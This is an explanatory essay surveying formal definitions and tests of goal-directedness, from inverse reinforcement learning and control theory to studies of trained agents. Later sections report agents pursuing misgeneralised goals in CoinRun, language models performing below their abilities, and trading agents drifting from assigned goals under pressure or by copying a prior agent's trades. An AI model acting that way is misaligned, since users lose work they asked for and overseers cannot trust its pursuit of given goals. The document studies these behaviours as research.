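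Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy and environment can leave its reward function ambiguous. In a numerical example from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), a program given both found a reward function that reproduced the policy closely but was clearly not the true one. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove this ambiguity, leaving only harmless differences such as doubling every reward. But this requires the agent to be optimal, which people and trained networks often are not.

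### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, errors and biases. If we observe the policy π, we need to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

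Any reward function can explain an agent's behavior if we pair it with a suitable planner. Suppose a woman plays chess with her nephew and loses. Each row of this table gives a reward function and a planner that together account for all her moves.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks for good moves but overlooks some threats |
| Nothing: the reward is always zero | Makes these moves whatever the reward is |
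| To make exactly the moves she made | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she made | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | Does what the planner in the first row would do for the opposite reward |

One way to choose a pair is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

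1. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward.
2. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
3. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of the three silly pairs in the middle of the table.
4. So the silly pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. The policy alone may not contain that information, since judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within the same person from day to day.

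Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair has the code "0". But the last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes hardly any code, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the woman wanted to win or to lose.

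People still agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call *normative assumptions*, such as that adults who play chess usually want to win, and that we can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Their result is about what can be inferred from a policy, so it doesn't show that the woman has no preference. Someone could also read the chess program's code, where the scoring rule and the search routine may be separate parts, and see which one is the planner.

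### Agent against device

One way to earn an attribution is to make it compete with a mechanical description. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually does whatever is best for reaching it. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

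P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of this behaviour if the system is an agent and D is its probability if the system is a device. Both A and D are averages over a whole list of possible agents or devices. This is what deals with the stone. An observer could put a goal on the list for every conceivable behaviour, but the agent hypothesis would then have to divide its probability among all of them and would predict nothing in particular.

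Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents each want one of the balloons and make a certain proportion of mistakes. Their devices choose each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of them, which allows roughly 10¹⁴ different rules. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

| Path | Favoured hypothesis | Approximate odds |
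|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device that reacts only to the square in front of it would be unlikely to get there.

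In another run, the system heads for the magenta balloon, then turns round and goes to the green one. The device hypothesis wins easily if the agents on the observer's list can never change their goals, but the agent hypothesis wins just as easily if they can change goals occasionally. Because the result depends on which agents the observer lists, Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

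The comparison also becomes less clear if the devices include every possible computer program. Some of those programs contain a goal and a planner, so the device hypothesis can describe any agent by writing out the planner, which makes the description longer. The agent hypothesis can then never be favoured by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also counting a program's running time. But a program that contains a goal and a planner is surely an agent as well as a device. The odds measure which description predicts the behaviour more economically, and a system can have a goal even when the odds favour neither description.

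### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe might therefore pass as an agent with the goal of stopping the water. They also point out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour can be described so briefly that mentioning a goal can't make the description shorter.

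They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, on ice that sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it tries to go left. If the ice got worse and sent the mouse the wrong way three quarters of the time, trying to go left would succeed 70 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the change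 would switch to left.

A second experiment can separate ends from means. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice if it cares about cheese, but keep adjusting if it likes the right-hand square for its own sake. Inverse reinforcement learning had no comparable way to decide between these explanations from a single policy.

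Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their goals, but only if certain assumptions hold. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every change to the system. The proof therefore covers ideally rational agents but not systems that pursue a goal imperfectly.

The definition also has an awkward result for trained networks. Suppose we rewired the maze so that the network's "left" moved the mouse right. The network's weights are fixed after training, so it would presumably keep choosing "left" and go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but that the training process is, since retraining in the rewired maze would produce a different policy. That process adapts to get reward, and the reward was for cheese. Reaching the corner would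 then be a goal of neither the network nor the training process, even though the network goes there. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. For designed machines, this is close to Jonas's view of torpedoes.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how long we give it to adapt. Someone on a bicycle with reversed steering falls off at first, but can learn to ride it. A bacterium with reversed steering might never learn, though its descendants could evolve to cope. If we allow a few days, the cyclist is an agent and the bacterium is not, but if we allow a million years, we may have to count the bacterium's whole lineage as an agent.

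### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse at a fork. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse may not be perfectly competent, so the hypothesis covers every level of skill, from always succeeding to always failing. For each level, we use the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does at getting cheese. At the fork, this policy turns towards the cheese with some probability q, whichever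 side it is on.

Suppose the mouse really turns towards the cheese with probability p. Its score in bits is the largest value, over all q, of

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1

The first two terms measure how well the hypothesis predicts the mouse's turns. The +1 comes from subtracting the result for a random guess, which gives each turn a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −1. The best choice of q is always p. For a mouse with p = 0.8, setting q to 0.8 gives 0.28 bits, while an overconfident q of 0.9 gives 0.21.

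| Turns towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their units the first two scores are 0.69 and 0.19. The measure captures only the regularity that a particular goal explains. A mouse that always turns right is completely predictable, but it scores 0 because it gets the cheese only half the time.

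In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's success rate would be by chance, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. One can give the score a minus sign when the mouse does worse than chance, but this does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the reversed reward. The measure assumes a competent or noisy planner, so it would not distinguish a mouse that wanted cheese but chose the actions least likely to get it from a mouse that hated cheese.

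The score has several other useful properties. It stays the same if all the utilities are doubled, and it is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect. This answers Jonas's worry that death would count as the goal of all behaviour, at least if nothing the animal does affects whether it dies. Longer tasks allow higher scores, because each decision adds evidence. A mouse that makes the single best turn at each of ten forks in a row can score 10 bits.

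If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can choose some variables, such as whether it gets the cheese, and search for the utility function over them that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The choice of variables is mainly what excludes the stone's trivial goal. If we included the system's own actions, we could reward whatever it does, so every system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

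They tested the measure on a grid with a cliff along the top row and a goal square in the top right corner. Policies that made more random moves scored lower. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal to two, three and four squares in each direction. The score for the task's reward function fell, because more policies now did well on it and success was weaker evidence that a policy was trying to maximize it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted the agent's behavior better than the function for which its policy was optimal.

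The same thing can happen with a chain of results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a cat's pounce affects how full its stomach is only through whether it catches the mouse. The cat's score for catching the mouse therefore can't be lower than its score for being full, even if it hunts only because it is hungry. This makes goals easier to detect, because we don't have to wait for the later result. But we also can't tell from a high score which result the cat is after. Okasha raised this difficulty about such sequences.

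### Goals for everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems can be treated as if they were rational agents, an idea they take from Dennett. They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist invents an environment for it, called a *teleo-environment*, in which each action leads to certain inputs and may also trigger a hidden success signal. This environment represents the robot's supposed beliefs about the world and its supposed goal, which is for the signal to occur at least once. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the robot if its behaviour is the best possible in that environment.

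Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour can be uniquely optimal in some teleo-environment if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. If tossing a coin to choose between left and right is the best policy, always going left must be just as good, so no goal can single out the coin-tosser. This argument can fail for systems with limited memory. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

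The attributed beliefs also have to change sensibly as the system gets new information. McGregor and colleagues find that these beliefs can follow Bayes' rule, but the system also has to update as if it had not yet succeeded. For example, a gunner who fires repeatedly in the dark and needs to hit a target at least once should aim each shot as if all the earlier ones missed, because if one of them hit, it doesn't matter where this one goes.

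A deterministic stone has goals on this account, so the account can't separate real goals from trivial ones. McGregor and colleagues don't intend it to; they say that it describes "as-if" agency and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They also consider it a strength that one system can have many permissible attributions, because taking the intentional stance is a choice. But their theorem implies that every system can be interpreted as a rational agent, so being interpretable as one isn't enough to give a system real goals.

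### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument consists of variations on MacDermott's mouse.

In one variation there is no cheese. No move is then better than any other for getting it, so wandering at random is as good as searching, and the measure gives the mouse a score of 0, the same as for a mouse that ignores cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this case makes the behavioural definition too permissive, since any agent would count as directed at anything beyond its influence, but it's hard to see how a score of 0 is permissive. The opposite complaint, that the definition is too strict, seems better, because a mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze may want cheese very much, as Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole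 wanted a mouse, and it still scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a low score means a lack of evidence, not a lack of a goal, and that we could get the evidence by putting cheese in some of the mazes.

In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so again every policy is optimal. Whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how we set up the problem. If we record only whether it ends up in the black hole, it scores 0. If we record which side it falls in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit. The first score measures evidence that the mouse is aiming for the black hole, and the second measures evidence that it is aiming to go left.

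The problem of *granularity* is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. We can add a condition to any goal and get a slightly different one, such as winning a tennis match in under two hours instead of just winning it. We can rule out many of these candidates by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with apple and seeing whether the mouse still comes. But no finite series of experiments can rule out all of them, and the results from the cliff show that the best-fitting goal may be narrower than the one an agent learned.

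Granularity seems to be a problem for human goals too, not just for machines or measures. If someone wants a coffee, there may be no fact about whether she wants it in a blue cup, because she has never considered it. We still know that she wants coffee and not a haircut. So granularity shows that goals can be vague in their details, but not that the observer decides what they are.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and both move at once. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop, but MacDermott's measure needs a causal diagram without loops. If the mice are competing, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, so predicting either mouse requires working out what it thinks the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

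That is a serious practical objection, especially for language-model agents that interact with people and with one another. It is weaker as an argument that there is nothing objective to measure. The molecules in a storm have paths even though nobody can calculate them all, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Dividing time into steps also removes some of the loop, because each mouse then responds to what the other did a moment ago.

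They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They take this to show that the same goal can have so many different internal forms that a probe won't find it. However, sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing a goal. Two networks can also compute exactly the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which makes it especially hard to identify what a network has learned from its raw weights.

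Their most general argument builds on Dennett's point that different attributions can predict the same behaviour well. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits a particular model, not a property of the system alone. They still accept such measures as tools in suitable settings, and recommend simulating many agents together to see how goal-directed behaviour develops.

### Does depending on a frame make a measure arbitrary?

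Abel and colleagues make a similar claim about agency as a whole. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking each of these properties, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

Whether a stick is part of the person who uses it to feel her way depends on where we draw her boundary. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own movement, but in less obvious cases, whether something is the source depends on which causes we include in the model. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal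 of giving that output. We need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and they call the choice of this principle arbitrary.

They are probably right that the answer depends on a frame, as the examples above suggest, from the list of devices to the side of the black hole. It is less clear that this makes the answer arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. Her speed is 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and neither is her real speed. But velocity isn't arbitrary, because once we choose the track as our frame, 105 is correct and 60 is wrong. We can also convert between the two answers by adding or subtracting 100, and observers in both frames agree about whether she will bump into a trolley in the aisle.

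Like velocity, a measure of goal-directedness depends on choices the observer makes, but once those are fixed, every observer gets the same value. For example, given the fork, the cheese and the family of policies, a mouse that takes the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits.

There is no general rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for reaching the left side, or Orseau's odds into MacDermott's bits. Sometimes, though, two frames fit together. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system made of a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of this system has two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to follow advice. A coarser model has one agent, which tries to get reward. Both models are correct, and we can see how the second arises from the first.

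If we allow every frame, no claim about goals holds in all of them, because some frame gives the stone a goal. But unlike the carriage and the track, these frames are not equally good. If the stone wanted to stay put, we would expect it to resist a push or roll back afterwards, and it does neither. We can avoid this failed prediction only by changing the goal after each push. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing frames, and leave comparing it with others to further research. If we use that principle and fix the frame before we see the behaviour, calling the choice "arbitrary" seems too strong.

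### The thermostat under four definitions

Comparing two thermostats makes the differences between the definitions clearer. One works properly and is set to 20 degrees, and the other has jammed so that the heating is always on.

| Definition | Working thermostat | Jammed thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: is "agent" the better hypothesis? | Roughly a tie | No, if 20 degrees is the only goal on the list |
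| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | Not by itself, but yes together with its designers | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does the goal of 20 degrees predict it? | 1 bit per decision | 0 bits |
| McGregor and colleagues: can we treat it as a rational agent? | Yes | Yes |

Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case. The descriptions "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short, so neither has much of an advantage.

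Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room even colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the designers and the thermostat together count as an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but their measure can be applied to one. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and the thermostat has to turn the heating on or off, the working thermostat always makes the right choice, like the mouse that always finds the cheese, and scores 1 bit. The jammed one is right only when the room is cold, so it scores 0. It would score 1 bit for the goal of making the room as hot as possible, which correctly describes its behavior but is hardly its purpose.

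These verdicts conflict only if we assume that all four definitions are about the same thing. A thermostat can behave very much as if it wanted 20 degrees, even though it is so simple that mentioning the goal doesn't shorten our description of it, and even though it can't cope with a new kind of heater. None of this shows whether the end is the thermostat's own. Three of the four verdicts would be the same if the thermostat had come together by accident, and none of the four refers to the occupant who wants a warm room.

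The thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too low is a better test of frames. With the dial at 20, its best-fitting goal is 22 degrees if we measure the room's temperature and 20 if we use the sensor's reading. We can convert one answer into the other by adding two, much as we could with the passenger on the train. But if someone repairs the sensor, the room settles at 20, and only the observer who described the goal as a sensor reading will have predicted that.

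## Testing for a goal by changing the agent's situation

Repairing the thermostat's sensor distinguishes between two descriptions of the thermostat's goal that had fitted its behaviour equally well, because they predict different temperatures after the repair. William T. Powers, an American engineer who began applying control theory to psychology in the 1950s, turned this kind of experiment into a general method, which he called the *test for the controlled variable*.

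### Disturbing a variable

Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Guess which variable the system is keeping steady.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable moves.
4. If it moves about as far as expected, try another guess. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance and whether the system can sense the variable.

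Suppose a room is at 20 degrees on a winter day. We calculate that opening a window would cool it by 6 degrees if the heating carried on as before. When we open it, the room cools by only 0.5 degrees, so something has cancelled eleven twelfths of the expected cooling.

Powers's equations turn this ratio into a measure of how strong the control is. If a disturbance would change a variable by D on its own, negative feedback reduces the change to

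D / (1 + G)

where G is the size of the *loop gain*. To get G, we multiply how strongly the system's action responds to the variable by how strongly that action affects the variable. In the room, 6 / (1 + G) = 0.5, so G is 11. With no feedback, G would be 0 and the room would cool by the full 6 degrees. Powers estimated that people in his tracking experiments had a G of at least 30 or so, which would have kept the cooling to about 0.2 degrees.

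A small change doesn't prove that there is a thermostat. The room may have thick stone walls that hold more heat than we allowed for, in which case we should have predicted a change of 0.5 degrees even without a thermostat. So we should check that the radiators get hotter after we open the window. We could also wrap the sensor so that it stays at 20 degrees whatever the room's temperature. If a thermostat was keeping the change small, the room should now cool by about 6 degrees.

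The method handles the marble in a bowl well. Our prediction of how far a push will move the marble already accounts for the bowl's slope, so the marble moves as far as expected. But a complete prediction for the room would include the thermostat, and the room would then also cool as far as expected. The test therefore requires us to leave the controller out of the prediction, so we need some idea of what the controller is before we start.

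In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) separates the two cases by their source of energy, much as the systems theorist's reply to Bedau did. He adds that a control system's resistance depends on its reference value as well as on the disturbance. A boiler would burn less fuel against the same cold air if the dial were set to 17.

### Finding the right variable

Powers imagined a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical. If the arm moves by only one degree, the soldier is evidently holding it down.

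The soldier is then told to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but it moves over several seconds, so he can't be trying to keep it in one position. We could radio the pilot and ask him to change course. If the arm follows the helicopter, the soldier is keeping it in line with the helicopter, and he controls its position only as a means of doing so. He may be pointing to obey the order, but we would need another test to find out.

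In a paper from 1978, Powers tried the method on people. A person sat at a screen with four markers, each of which a computer moved up and down at random. The person had one handle, which pushed two of the markers one way and the other two the opposite way. Powers asked the person to choose a marker and hold it steady, and then worked out which one it was from a *stability factor*:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

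The expected variance is how much a marker would move if the handle and the random disturbances were unrelated. A marker that nobody is controlling therefore scores about 0 in a long run. Controlled markers typically scored between −4 and −9, which means that their typical movement was between a fifth and a tenth of what we would expect. When Powers covered the controlled marker with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the other markers made no difference.

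Powers then asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. They could keep two markers level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three in a straight line. He counted at least 16 things that a person could control with the same handle, though only one at a time. An experimenter who checked only the positions of the four markers might conclude that the person had no goal.

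The experiments also show how misleading correlations can be. The handle's position usually correlated less than 0.1 with the marker the person was controlling, and more than 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person couldn't see. Someone looking for the cause of the hand movements might dismiss the marker as irrelevant. Similarly, a house's heating bill follows the weather outside much more closely than it follows the living room temperature, because the thermostat keeps that temperature nearly constant.

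When an action has two results, we can sometimes tell which one the agent wants by offering one without the other. Yin's example is a man who carries a sofa from a truck into his living room and gets tired. To find out whether he is doing it for the exercise, we can offer to carry the sofa for him. He will probably accept gladly if he wants the sofa in the living room, and insist on carrying it himself if he wants to be tired.

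### What the test can't show

A system can fail the test and still have the goal. Yin points out that in a hurricane a pigeon may move much like a rock of the same mass. Similarly, a room with a small boiler may cool by 5 degrees on a very cold day even though its thermostat works. A negative result is informative only if the system could have overcome the disturbance.

A system can also pass the test without our knowing exactly what its goal is. Opening the window affects the air temperature, the wall temperature and the occupant's comfort, and the heating counteracts all three effects. To tell which one is the goal, we need a disturbance that affects only one of them. A humidifier might make the occupant less comfortable without changing the temperature much, and the thermostat would not respond. Each such experiment rules out some candidate goals, but never all of them.

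Passing the test doesn't show whose goal it is, either. Yin describes experiments on frogs whose brains had been disconnected from their spinal cords. The frogs used a hind leg to wipe an irritant off a forelimb, and they still reached it after the experimenters moved the forelimb, though this took a quite different movement. The spinal cord evidently controls where the leg goes, but it is much less clear that the frog wants to be rid of the irritant.

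Yin thinks that an animal's reference values are its own, whereas a thermostat has no preferred temperature because the preference belongs to its user. He may be right, but the room cools by 0.5 degrees whether the preference is the thermostat's or the user's, so his distinction must depend on where the reference value comes from.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to trained agents several years ago. Besides the maze, they tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

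In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to use them for a different goal from the one its trainers intended. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would have lost an ability instead.

When we move the coin, as when we open the window, we need to know what would happen if nothing were tracking the variable. An agent that ignores the coin will still get it quite often, because it may lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeats the experiment, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

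Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin, and their agent missed the real coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The agent may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, but far less than we would expect if its goal were to collect it.

Moving the coin rules out reaching the coin as the agent's goal, but it leaves at least two other goals that coincided with it in training. The agent might have been heading for the wall or just going right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by making the wall permeable.

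| Situation | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to go right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Wall that lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or comes back to it | Carries on through | Carried on through, all 114 times |

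The critic, the part of the system that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. If we had inferred the agent's goal from the critic, we would have chosen the wall and wrongly predicted what the agent did next.

Even this doesn't rule out every other goal. For example, the agent might be trying to get as far as possible from where it started. To test that, we could start it at the right-hand end and see whether it runs left. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and claim only to have found a plausible one.

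"Going right" may also be too simple to count as a goal, because an agent that just moves right and jumps whenever something is in its way would behave in much the same way. The maze is better evidence because reaching the top right corner often requires going down or left first. If an agent takes a different detour in every new maze and still reaches the corner, its behavior is hard to describe as a habit of moving in one direction.

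In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was a colour or a shape, and if the designers had never considered the question, it would be odd to insist that their goal was one or the other.

Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had been a way to open chests, but the agent now seemed to be doing it for its own sake. It might also just have been bad at counting how many keys it needed. An experimenter could check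 by removing the chests and seeing whether the agent still collects keys.

A little variety in training can change the result. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. But varying the coin's position only helps to distinguish the coin from its position, so if the coin is always yellow, the agent may still have learned to look for yellow things.

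### Whether a language model does its best

A language model can receive its goal in words, so an experimenter knows what it is supposed to be doing. But when it does badly, we can't immediately tell whether it was unable to do better or wasn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. They define its goal-directedness as

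(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 18 by making full use of its abilities. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it scores two thirds, because it gained two of the three centimetres available above the random average. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as they allow.

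In the experiment, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent, so it needed several. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower in which the model chose the two blocks that looked tallest, given errors of that size. From this they estimated how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it had for the single block.

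In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, Everitt and colleagues replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to a fifth of the replies it received. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

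Most of the models performed below their ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but did not. The ranking of the models was fairly similar across tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model had to decide whether to rebuild it.

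Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues assume that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one, so its performance on the short task shows what it can do. This seems reasonable, and they found that longer inputs alone didn't explain the decline on long tasks. A more serious difficulty is that a model with a low score may have tried only half-heartedly to build the tower, or may have been pursuing another goal as well. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such goals could conflict with measuring a block ten times.

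Adding an action that returns twenty measurements at once could test whether the model avoids extra measurements because they make its work longer. If so, it should use the new action. If it still takes only one measurement, brevity is probably not the reason.

These eight models are now old, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those available at the time often made up the environment's replies. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent remained successful at reaching a square on a grid after changes to the grid that left the task equally difficult.

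### Drifting from an assigned goal

Another way to test an assigned goal is to pressure the agent to abandon it. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents trade shares in a simulation. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and the agent then received messages pushing it towards the other goal. In some versions, the agent also pursued a different goal for a time as a means to its main one, and the experimenters observed whether it returned to the main goal.

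All the agents drifted under pressure, whichever of the two goals they started with. They drifted more when they had spent longer on the instrumental goal. A more forceful prompt reminding the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

An agent that gives up a profit goal for an emissions goal because messages keep telling it to has exchanged one outside party's goal for another's, so this drift shouldn't be read as the agent's own goals emerging. The period of instrumental work is more interesting because the agent can lose track of its main goal without anyone arguing with it, but the goal it continues to pursue was also given to it.

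How far agents drifted also depended on which goals were competing. If, under equal pressure, they drifted more easily from the profit goal to the emissions goal than the reverse, that would suggest a leaning that didn't come from the prompt. It could have come from training, or one goal might just be easier to act on in the simulation.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, with ten runs in each condition. GPT-4o-mini drifted in response to the original pressure messages, but newer models from several developers strongly resisted them, so the earlier finding that every agent drifts is out of date.

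When the newer models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, and could see its earlier trades, they often continued in the same direction. They may have treated those trades as evidence of what their user really wanted, or they may simply have continued the pattern, as language models learn to do in the first stage of their training. One could test which explanation is right by telling the model that the earlier trades were another agent's mistakes. A model trying to work out what its user wanted should then return to the assigned goal, but one continuing the pattern might not.

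*Inherited Goal Drift* also put agents in charge of a hospital emergency room, with five runs in each condition. It instructed them to give priority to insured patients but pressured them to treat the most seriously ill first. Many people would want an agent to drift in that situation. A useful follow-up would reverse the experiment, telling the agent to treat the sickest patients first and pressuring it to favour the insured. If the agent gave way much less often, that would be evidence that it leans towards helping the sick regardless of its prompt. That leaning would probably come from its developers' training rather than from its users.

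### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

A more direct way to look for unassigned goals is to ask the model what it prefers. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that the more capable a model was, the better its choices fitted a single utility function.

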